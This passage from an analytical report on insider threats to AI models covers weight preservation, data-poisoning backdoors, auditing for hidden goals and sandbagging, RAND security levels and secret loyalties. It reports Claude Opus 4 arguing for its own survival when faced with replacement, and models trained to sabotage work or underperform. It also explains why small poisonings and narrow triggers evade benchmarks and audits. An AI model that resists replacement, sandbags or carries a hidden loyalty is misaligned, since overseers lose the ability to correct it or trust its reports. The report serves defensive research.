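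The recorded cases also don't involve AI models, and an equivalent loss at an AI developer would probably be more serious. A company can usually rebuild a virtual machine from its installation files and settings, and Cisco got Webex Teams running again within two weeks. A developer that lost every copy of a model's weights could not rebuild them this way, even with all of its code and data.

### Who pays to protect a retired model

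Cisco's refunds are exactly the sort of cost that Banerjee and Aarne have in mind when they rate availability as "well-addressed by market incentives", and the refunds gave the company every reason to restore the service quickly. (They did not, however, give it enough reason to lock out a former engineer beforehand.)

A developer that loses a retired model has no customers to refund. Market pressure affects retired models mainly by leading developers to retire them. Anthropic explains in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number, so offering ten old models would cost about ten times as much as offering one.

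Storing old weights, by contrast, is cheap. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, one copy of the 141-billion-weight version of WizardLM-2 would cost less than $6 a month, and a model ten times larger would cost less than $60. A developer therefore has little financial reason to delete old weights. But because they cost so little and earn nothing, it also has little financial reason to check that they are still there, test the backups or watch who has access to them.

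Developers also have some weaker incentives to keep old models. Hugging Face needed an old model's checkpoints to find the fault in SmolLM3, and a developer may want its old models for similar comparisons or for a legal dispute. Users sometimes want them back as well. But these benefits are occasional and hard to predict, and losing them does not show up as an expense.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

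On 4 November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward". It will keep them for at least as long as the company exists, under the terms of that promise.

That covers every Claude model the public has used, but leaves out other things an insider could erase, such as intermediate checkpoints and models that Anthropic trained but never released or used much. The company did not define "significant". It also made no promise about training data or the software needed to run an old model.

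Anthropic later added an exception for "extreme cases" in its constitution for Claude, a document that describes how it wants the model to think and behave. The constitution gives one example, a legal requirement to delete the weights, but its wording allows for others. It also adds that Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist, but does not promise to do so.

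Anthropic gave four reasons for the promise. Some users find particular models especially useful or compelling, even when newer ones are more capable. Researchers can still learn from old models, particularly by comparing them with new ones. Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences that retirement affects, which the company calls the most speculative of its reasons. The fourth is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, particularly by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario offered none, it behaved in ways Anthropic found concerning. The company hopes that models will be less inclined to do this if retirement is less final. That is plausible, but the announcement included no test of whether the promise changes a model's behaviour.

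The announcement also didn't cover how many copies the company keeps, where they are or who can delete them. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a list of locations would help a thief, but it means outsiders have to take the promise on trust. If an employee erased a retired Claude model, no user would notice, and Anthropic could break its promise without knowing it.

A company can preserve a model without letting people use it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers and, on request, to programmers. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it is not committing to do this for every model. In *Model deprecations*, a reference page for customers, it says it hopes to make past models public again "at some point". A side benefit of continued use is that people who talk to Opus 3 every week would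 soon notice if it vanished.

How other developers compare is less clear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, welcomed the commitments in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* as "steps beyond anything I’ve seen at other AI labs". That was one observer's impression at the time of the announcement, and a developer may keep its old weights without promising to. Developers that publish their weights have less need for such a promise because strangers will probably keep copies, as happened with WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

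### Every copy is another target for theft

Keeping more copies of a model's weights reduces the risk of losing the model but increases the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that over ten years each copy has a 5% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen, independently of the others. Keeping three copies instead of one would cut the chance of losing every copy from 5% to about 0.01% (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), but raise the chance that at least one is stolen from 1% to nearly 3%.

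The assumption that copies are lost independently fails if one administrator can delete all three. The chance of losing the model is then at least the chance that this person decides to delete it, however many copies there are. The extra copies give thieves more targets and add hardly any protection against sabotage. They are worth the added risk of theft only if different people control them.

Encryption helps because a thief who takes an encrypted file can't read it without the key. But the thief may steal the key too, and losing it makes every encrypted copy unreadable. A technique called secret sharing addresses both problems by dividing the key among several people. In one common arrangement, five people each hold a share, and any three shares can rebuild the key. Roughly speaking, the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on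 that parabola. Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two, so two people who pool their shares learn nothing about the key.

If any *k* of *n* shares are enough to rebuild the key, a thief needs *k* shares, and a saboteur has to destroy *n* − *k* + 1. With five shares and a threshold of three, both numbers are three, so no single person can steal or destroy the key. However, someone with access to the storage could still delete the encrypted files, and anyone who controls the machine on which the key is rebuilt could copy it there.

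Retired models are easier to protect from theft than current ones. A model in service has to be on many machines that answer requests from the internet, while a retired one can be stored encrypted on two or three drives in different buildings, since it is acceptable for retrieval to take a week. Many old models are also less attractive to steal once anyone can download a better one for free. An exception would be an old model with a dangerous ability that public models still lack. A careful developer might reasonably keep fewer copies of such a model and accept a higher risk of losing it.

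### Deletion that the law or safety requires

A lock that stops a saboteur from deleting a model also stops a developer with a good reason to delete it. A court might order a company to destroy a model trained on data it had no right to use. If the company had put a ten-year lock on the weights, it could not obey without closing the storage account and losing everything else in it. Shorter locks that staff renew every few months avoid this problem, but they leave the weights unprotected whenever somebody forgets to renew them.

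A developer can also delete a model by destroying its encryption key. This makes the weights unreadable even on a locked server or an old tape that nobody has wiped yet, although a court would have to accept that an unreadable file counts as a deleted one. The developer therefore needs a procedure for destroying keys. Because that procedure is also the most dangerous one for an insider to control, it makes sense to give it the longest waiting period and the strictest approval requirements.

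Safety concerns are usually more urgent than court orders, but few require permanent deletion within the hour. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can take it out of service to stop people from using it and decide later whether to delete the stored weights. The decision is harder if thieves are already inside the network, because deleting the weights may be the only way to keep them from being stolen, and a waiting period would give the thieves more time. An offline copy solves much of this problem, since staff can then wipe the online copies immediately without losing the model.

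A waiting period before deleting a public model can defeat the purpose, because it gives people time to copy the model. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models made to imitate real people. Users had made pornography with many of these models without those people's consent. Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time before removal. Users organised an archive on the chat service Discord and copied the models, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. ABC News reports that David Thiel, the Stanford researcher who reported the abuse images in LAION, has called for models trained on them to be withdrawn. A publisher can withdraw its own copy of a model but can't delete copies on other people's computers.

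A developer that suspects an employee of tampering with a model has another reason not to delete it quickly. The altered weights may be the best evidence of what the employee did. If that employee is the one proposing the deletion on safety grounds, colleagues should at least keep an offline copy.

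## Experiments on finding a hidden change in a trained model

The recorded cases don't show whether anyone would notice a backdoor in a model's weights. Researchers study this by deliberately altering models and checking which tests reveal the change. Because they know what they did to each model, they can tell when a test is wrong, which they couldn't do with a commercial model that may or may not have been altered.

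### How few documents can plant a backdoor

The figure of 250 poisoned documents in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation comes from an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to create a simple backdoor that made the model write gibberish when a certain trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

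With 100 documents the backdoor did not work, but with 250 it worked at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents totaled about 420,000 tokens at every model size. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for the largest model and more for each new generation. Because the number of poisoned documents stays nearly constant as datasets grow, spot checks are almost useless. If the documents in the largest dataset average 1,000 tokens, roughly one in a million is poisoned, and a colleague who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of seeing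 a poisoned one.

The exact number of documents matters little to a data engineer with write access to the dataset, who could add 5,000 about as easily as 250. The greater worry for insider risk is that an attack using only 250 would leave little for anyone else to find.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed to implant the backdoor. They note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

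It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish, however, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach it something subtle. The researchers also did not check whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic post-training, though in one test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The leading commercial models have far more than 13 billion weights. Banerjee and Aarne cite one case with a larger model, DeepSeek R1. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that later let users get round the model's safety training. This was not a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much text was needed.

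In a later experiment with a more harmful behaviour, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) trained models of up to 4 billion weights as agents that could run commands on a user's computer. Poisoned pre-training text gave the agents a backdoor that made them issue a harmful command, and the backdoor survived clean post-training. With one type of trigger, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With another type, the largest model did so on only 10.5%.

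Training the model to issue the command took far more poisoned documents than training it to produce gibberish: about half a million, or 0.1% of the training text. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 for the weaker type of trigger, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of requests, and they tried this in only one training run. The figure of 250 documents therefore does not apply to backdoors in general. Both experiments also used simple, fixed responses, and neither measured what it would take to teach a model to favour one company whenever a situation left room for judgement.

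### Why benchmarks catch damage but miss a backdoor

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because developers already measure capability with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and performance monitoring. Hugging Face caught the accidental fault in its SmolLM3 model that way.

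A backdoor doesn't necessarily lower any of these scores. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned agents issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts when the request didn't contain the trigger.

Training loss doesn't help either. If the 13-billion-weight model in the gibberish experiment made ten times its usual error on every poisoned token, its average error would rise by less than 0.002%, because those tokens were only 0.00016% of the text. That rise would be far too small for an engineer to see on a graph.

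Some targeted changes are easier to catch. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary evaluations to reveal a systematic political bias, since it would affect answers to questions that testers already ask. The difficulty depends largely on how often the altered behaviour appears in the conditions that testers think to try. If only one prompt in a million triggers it, 2,000 randomly chosen test conversations have about a 0.2% chance of including such a prompt.

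Sabotage can also be selective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models and another tried to work out which were hiding their abilities. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had not been sabotaged, but the first team had given some of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the second team.

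After 160 hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two underperforming models and flagged all three clean ones. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, and finished with two correct, slightly worse than the average from tossing a coin. The result is discouraging, but five models are too few to estimate a general success rate, and the team that built them was trying hard to win.

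In the same experiment, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the underperforming models to full performance. This training sometimes improved clean models too, so an improvement did not prove tampering. But a developer worried about this kind of sabotage could apply the remedy to every model without first working out which ones need it.

### Searching for a hidden goal

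Several of these experiments follow the design of an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring of its answers and to keep this objective secret. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

Three out of four is a good result, but the teams knew they were taking part in an exercise. A reviewer at a company usually doesn't have that reason to keep looking after the ordinary tests find nothing wrong. The exercise is also hard to repeat, because anyone who has learned the answer can't take part again.

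Anthropic therefore gave the same model to an AI agent, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools that read the model's internal activity and a tool that searched the training data by meaning were key to the agent's success. Anthropic had used this test while developing the agent, so the success rate may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

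Sheshadri and colleagues tried a similar agent on a much wider range of targets. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as success.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the altered model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. But success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the altered models. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. An insider could use any training method, so the higher average can't be relied on to predict success in a real case.

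Reading internal activity had mixed results. It raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession, partly because the agent wasted effort on false leads. Some individual results were much better. For example, one tool helped the agent discover a model's bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts, up from one.

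In another case, the altered model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that read the model's internal activity helped. The agent found the change with a tool that got the model to write the user's side of a conversation. The model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

All 56 models contained a hidden change, so the experiment did not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included clean models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were which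 then reviewed the results and classified all five correctly within two hours.

Only one of the three saboteurs stood out in the agent's summaries and average scores. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but it went unnoticed among thousands of conversations in which even the harmless versions sometimes behaved erratically. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores.

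Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide, and they expect subtle sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. A narrow change may also escape an audit that relies on conversation alone. In a 2026 experiment, auditors who could only prompt a model failed to identify a narrow loyalty that researchers had installed.

### Auditors who can retrain the model or read its activity

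An auditor who can finetune a model, not just chat with it, can try a different kind of test. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small fraction of the weights to change. They expected a model that already had the behaviour to pick it up more readily than one learning it from scratch.

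The first test used five altered models, each paired with a clean control. Ten prompting techniques failed to tell the pairs apart, but light retraining separated all five. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. After training on 5% of the adjustable weights, it showed this behaviour at 64% of the level that full training produced. Two other behaviours, which the model was not known to have, stayed at zero.

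The auditor needs at least a rough guess about the hidden behaviour. For seven of the *AuditBench* models, examples on a related topic were enough. The auditor also needs something to compare the model with, such as a similar model without the behaviour. The method is promising but unproven, because Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with others in a realistic audit.

Other methods are meant to describe a model's internal activity in words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a tool of this kind on twelve models trained to conceal a word. The tool had been trained on the original models, and the researchers applied it unchanged to the altered copies. Its descriptions named the concealed word at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text. That would help an auditor who had some idea what to look for, but an auditor with no idea would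 have to pick the word out of everything else the tool produced.

Such descriptions can also be fluent and wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether an automated check could tell a true description from false ones. The check always picked the true description over a description of unrelated activity. When the alternative was the same description with one, two or four claims made false, it picked correctly only 56% to 64% of the time, not much better than guessing. More training does not reliably fix these tools. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that extended training made them worse at some auditing tasks.

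Other researchers train models to report on themselves. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) presents a method for getting models to report hidden objectives without access to their training data or internal activity. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on, trained on many models with known behaviours, that makes a model report what it has learned. With some help in summarising the reports, this method identified models that researchers had trained to answer encoded harmful requests. An auditor would still need to test for any reported behaviour, because a model can also report things it does not do, as Sheshadri and colleagues found when they adjusted models' internal activity to make them more honest.

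### False alarms when altered models are rare

Even a much better test than any of these would produce mostly false alarms if few models have been altered. Suppose a test catches 90% of altered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and one model in 1,000 is altered. These figures are invented for the example, since nobody knows the real ones. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
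|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

For every true alarm there are about 56 false ones (4,995 ÷ 90), so fewer than 2% of flagged models have been altered. A company testing 20 models a year would get a false alarm about once a year and a true one about once every 55 years. After a decade of false alarms, its staff might reasonably stop taking them seriously.

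A second test helps if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it has the same error rates and the company runs it on the flagged models, 81 altered and about 250 clean models remain flagged, or roughly three false alarms for each altered model found. But the two tests together now miss 19 of the 100 altered models. In practice, the errors may well be related, because a clean model that behaves unusually could trigger a false alarm on both tests.

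Evidence from outside the test makes a larger difference. Suppose investigators find that someone changed the training code without approval, and therefore put the chance of tampering at one in ten. The same test would then give two true alarms for each false one. The test can therefore be valuable when there is a specific reason to suspect tampering, even if it is nearly useless for screening every model.

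Passing the test is also informative in this example, since only about one in 9,500 models that pass is altered. But that figure assumes the test catches 90% of the changes an insider might make. Researchers can measure a catch rate only on changes they already know about, and an insider who knows the test could choose a change it is likely to miss.

### What follows for prevention and for auditors' access

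No test in these experiments could reliably show that a finished model was unaltered, so a developer is better off stopping an unauthorised change before training than trying to find it later. Hu and colleagues conclude that the source of pre-training data is part of an agent's security, and that developers can't rely on post-training to undo the effects of bad data. They also recommend limiting which commands an agent may run, or asking a person to confirm risky ones, which reduces the damage even if nobody finds the trigger.

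The experiments are a good reason to give auditors access to both the weights and the training data. An auditor who can only chat with a model can't lightly retrain it or read its internal activity. Neither method is guaranteed to find a hidden change, and the best tools in *AuditBench* worked through prompts, but auditors with the weights can try all of these methods and check whether the results agree.

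Finding a trigger by guessing prompts can take an enormous number of attempts, but an auditor with the training data can search it for the poisoned examples, which may still be there. This search fails if the insider changed the weights directly or removed the poisoned examples before the auditor saw the dataset. Auditors therefore need the data that the training run actually used, from a record that the people who ran it could not edit.

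Giving auditors copies of the weights would increase the risk of theft, but a developer can reduce that risk by letting auditors run their tests on its machines. Some services already let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, and Kane and colleagues suggest adapting these services so that auditors could lightly retrain a model.

The people who trained a model should not choose the tests for its audit. The audit's result applies only to the version the auditors examined, so before users rely on it, someone else should check that this version's hash matches that of the model on the servers.

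## Expert assessments of the insider risk, from engineers to chief executives

Developers and governments rely largely on expert judgement to estimate how likely someone is to change a model, because there are too few recorded cases to calculate it. Experiments show only how hard such a change is to find.

### What interviews, lists and scenarios can show

Experts who have worked in intelligence or corporate security know of cases that never became public, so interviews with them can partly fill the gaps in the public record. But readers can't check those cases, and experts who often talk to one another may make the same mistakes.

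Some assessments list the routes an attacker could take. Such a list helps a company find weaknesses it has overlooked, but it doesn't measure the risk, because one easy route may matter more than ten difficult ones.

Banerjee and Aarne open *AI Integrity* with a scenario set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies. In it, Chinese intelligence operatives use engineers' credentials to get into an AI company and poison a coding agent, which then puts subtle flaws into the software of banks, defence contractors and government agencies. The company takes nine months to find out.

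The scenario shows why a single model could be worth attacking, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps has a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five succeed is about 17%. Attackers can choose among many plans, though, so the chance that some attack works is higher than the chance that this one does.

### RAND's five security levels

The most detailed of these assessments is *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which the research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and most of the others came from government security, the security industry or independent AI work, but only two of the 32 specialised in insider threats.

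RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. It included a method if it found evidence of past use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely to emerge, or if several of them vouched for cases that were still secret. One group of five methods relies on human sources, for example by bribing an employee or getting an accomplice hired.

The experts rated each method's feasibility from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Each score refers to a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary security. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND combined their numbers and remarks into a rough average. A score of 4 therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance of success, and the scores don't measure how often anyone attempts these attacks.

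The experts gave very different answers about bribery and other human methods, but they largely agreed that insiders are a significant risk and that companies should put significant effort into reducing it. This agreement is a good reason to spend money on the problem, though it does not show how often insiders attack.

RAND then defined five security levels according to which attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

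| Level | Attackers | What it assumes about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not in the definition, though staff get only the access they need |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Excluded, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at this level |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Covered by an insider threat programme, fewer people with access and joint approval of sensitive actions |
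| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Covered by a more advanced programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Nobody has unsupervised physical access |

A company could therefore reach SL2 without planning for insiders. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates at SL3 because defending against them takes a similar investment. Defending against an employee working for a leading intelligence agency would presumably require SL4 or SL5, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

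The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few tens at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. Cutting access reduces the chance of a hostile insider. If each person with access had a one-in-1,000 chance of turning hostile in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 63% among 1,000 people and 2% among 20. However, the people with access are also best placed to notice misuse, and an executive could more easily fill a group of 20 with loyal staff.

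RAND's assessment covers only theft. It calls integrity and availability important but leaves them outside its scope, and its list of attack methods omits poisoning training data. A company at SL3 might therefore still have little protection against an employee who alters or deletes a model. Some of the measures would help, such as joint approval and regular comparison of systems with a known good configuration, but others would not, such as SL4's hardware limits on how fast data can leave the storage that holds the weights.

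### Why Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely

Banerjee and Aarne deal with the tampering that RAND left out. They rate states as the most likely attackers, and insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely. They also consider AI agents with goals of their own, which they expect to be capable of such attacks soon. They exclude criminal gangs because tampering with a model earns less than theft or extortion.

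They explain the insider rating by saying that the risk of prosecution deters some insiders, but that those who do act are more likely to succeed because they already have access and know where the monitoring is weak.

The rating is Banerjee and Aarne's own judgement, and they give no number or time period for it. Their categories also overlap. If a foreign state recruits an employee, the attack belongs in both, so insiders may contribute to more of the total risk than the "moderately likely" rating suggests.

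Banerjee and Aarne describe insiders as foreign recruits, ideologues and people with a personal grievance. ByteDance's account of its intern fits the last description, but the xAI employee who changed Grok's prompt in February 2025, apparently believing it would help, fits none of them. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition from US government policy that includes unwitting harm. They also count AI models as insiders.

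### Vetting staff under the SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of its standard, version 0.1. Unlike RAND's assessment, the draft covers integrity and availability as well as theft.

Under the draft, a company gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to the most important models and the systems that protect them. All staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews the employee and their referees. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring raises a concern.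 Staff at the middle level and above must report foreign contacts. Two people must approve critical operations on protected models, and if the operation involves the weights, at least one of them must have a job at the highest level.

Vetting mostly examines a person's past, but a grievance can begin after hiring, as ByteDance says its intern's did. The draft therefore also requires monitoring that intensifies at higher levels. It builds on US government guidance that cites "compelling evidence" that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some insider crimes. But plenty of unhappy employees never harm anyone, so these signs would produce many false alarms. The same guidance warns that using personnel records in this way could raise serious privacy concerns.

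Thiergart and colleagues leave several large questions open. They don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to resist the most capable states without government help, or how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. It is also unclear whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring they want, which is a serious problem because so many of the industry's offices are in California.

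The draft's agreement with RAND about insiders is weaker evidence than it seems, because the draft builds on RAND's levels and three security specialists contributed to both: Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud.

The draft also bases sensitivity levels on access, not authority. A chief executive who never accesses the weights might need less vetting than the engineer who carries out the executive's orders, depending on how the task force's separate framework defines the levels.

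### Why executives are the hardest insiders to control

Banerjee and Aarne base their argument about executives on the premise that senior leaders can often override security controls. How far this is true depends on the company. If software blocks changes that lack two approvals, an executive without an account can't make such a change personally. But they may be able to order someone to switch off the rule, and replace anyone who refuses.

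The next premise is that executives can justify unusual access as a business need. Security staff might question a junior engineer who copied a model at night but accept a vague explanation from the chief executive.

Executives may also influence the review that follows, since they can often choose who investigates and may control the investigators' pay and promotion. Some of RAND's SL4 measures would help here, although RAND recommends them as protection against states. These measures include giving the security team authority to put security ahead of other people's wishes, and vetting investors and others in positions of influence.

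The last premise concerns motive. Banerjee and Aarne expect the temptation to grow if a company's AI suddenly becomes far more capable. A chief executive with secret control of such a system could automate campaigns to influence policy and public opinion, or have agents work for their private interests.

They cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as historical support. Volkswagen is the closest comparison, because its engine software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted, much as a model with a backdoor behaves well under ordinary testing. All three frauds went on for years with employees' help, so an executive's authority can evidently keep people quiet for a long time. But all three were eventually discovered, and a list of famous frauds leaves out plots that nobody discovered and plots that failed because somebody refused to take part.

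These premises make a good case that executives are the hardest insiders to control, but not that they are the most likely to tamper with a model. Few chief executives have the time or current technical skill to do it alone, and many have a fortune that depends on the company's reputation.

### How secret loyalties differ

An executive who controls training could order engineers to give a model a secret loyalty. Such a model serves a person or organisation that researchers call its principal, which could be a government, a company or the executive. Secret loyalties differ in how broadly they activate and in how much freedom the model has to choose its actions. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

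| | Fixed action | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Activates only on a trigger | Puts one particular flaw into code when a password appears | Looks for ways to help the principal when it receives a secret signal |
| Looks for opportunities in every task | Recommends the principal's product whenever it is relevant | Advances the principal's interests by whatever means seem best |

A secret loyalty with a narrow trigger is hard to find by testing. One example is the model in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), which only encouraged extremists to act when this would help a particular politician. But a narrow loyalty is also of limited use to whoever the model serves, because they have to foresee when the model should act. A broad loyalty could be far more useful, but it gives testers more chances to notice a pattern unless the model can judge when it is safe to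 act.

Banerjee and Aarne consider this kind of independent scheming the most serious long-term threat. They think current models lack the intelligence and awareness for it, but that poisoned data that produces a simple bias today could produce a scheming model once models are more capable. Models may become that capable soon. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies, although they don't attribute those attempts to a hidden principal.

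### Would people talk, and would anyone have noticed?

The chance that an insider plot is exposed depends more on how many people know about it than on how many help carry it out. At a large company, one person can rarely train, test and release a model alone, but not every helper has to know the purpose. The engineer who starts a training run, for example, may have no idea what is in the data. If each person who knows the secret has a 5% chance per year of revealing it, a group of ten has a 40% chance of exposure within a year, and a pair has about 10%. The sceptical objection that too many people would have to cooperate is therefore convincing for a plot that needs a whole department, but much less so for one that needs only an executive and a trusted engineer.

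Banerjee and Aarne accept that fear for the company's reputation should also deter tampering. It probably deters executives and founders most, since they have the most to lose if customers leave. An employee with a grievance may want to hurt the company, and one working for a foreign state may not care what happens to it. Deterrence also depends on the chance of discovery, which the experiments suggest could be low for a well-hidden change.

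Another objection is that nobody has publicly confirmed a secret loyalty in a deployed model. xAI says nobody intended Grok 4 to search for Elon Musk's opinions. The lack of confirmed cases is more reassuring if investigators would probably have found a real one. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% chance that some deployed model has a secret loyalty. Finding none lowers that chance to about 0.5% if investigators would find 90% of such loyalties, but only to 4.5% if they would find 10%. Because nobody knows the right starting figure, the lack of cases is also a reason to distrust any confident estimate that the risk is high.

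### When an order from the top is illegitimate

Another fair objection is that developers are entitled to decide their models' values, since somebody has to and the result will always partly reflect that person's views. Banerjee and Aarne compare this with the editorial policies of news networks and the moderation rules of social media companies. They think the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred in human organisations and that autonomous AI could erase it. A journalist who dislikes a policy can resign or complain in public, whereas a developer can retrain a model that resists.

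When the person in charge orders a change, the more useful questions are whether they kept it secret, broke the company's stated process or stood to benefit privately, since asking whether they had permission makes little sense.

Secrecy alone doesn't make a change illegitimate. Companies keep some safety rules confidential so people can't get round them, and few users would be shocked to learn that such rules exist. Hiding whose interests a model serves is different, because many users would stop trusting its answers if they knew.

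A breach of process is easier to prove if the company has written the process down. In May 2025, for example, xAI could say that someone had bypassed its review of Grok's prompt. But an engineer who fixes a dangerous fault without approval also breaches the process. A chief executive can avoid a breach by changing the rules beforehand.

Private benefit may reveal a motive, but many proper decisions benefit the person who makes them. For example, a manager may earn a bigger bonus if the shop's chatbot openly recommends the shop's own brand. An executive who secretly gives a model their own politics, however, may not gain any money.

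Suppose a chief executive orders that a model never criticise the company's largest investor. If the company publishes the rule, people may dislike it, but they can use another model. If the board approves the rule and tells nobody else, the company has followed its process but still misleads its users. If only the executive and one engineer know, neither users nor the board can object.

The most important test therefore seems to be whether someone hid the change from people entitled to object, because hiding it prevents them from correcting the decision. A breach of process or a private benefit is useful mainly as evidence of why someone hid it. An engineer who receives such an order could ask for it in writing and ask to show it to someone who doesn't report to the executive. A refusal would be a warning sign but not proof, since a company may have good reasons to keep an unreleased product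 confidential.

### How AI agents extend one person's reach

An insider who once needed colleagues' help can now hand much of the work to AI agents. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to company figures cited by Pistillo and colleagues. That is close to the 95% in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario for 2028. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent labour for every workday of human labour.

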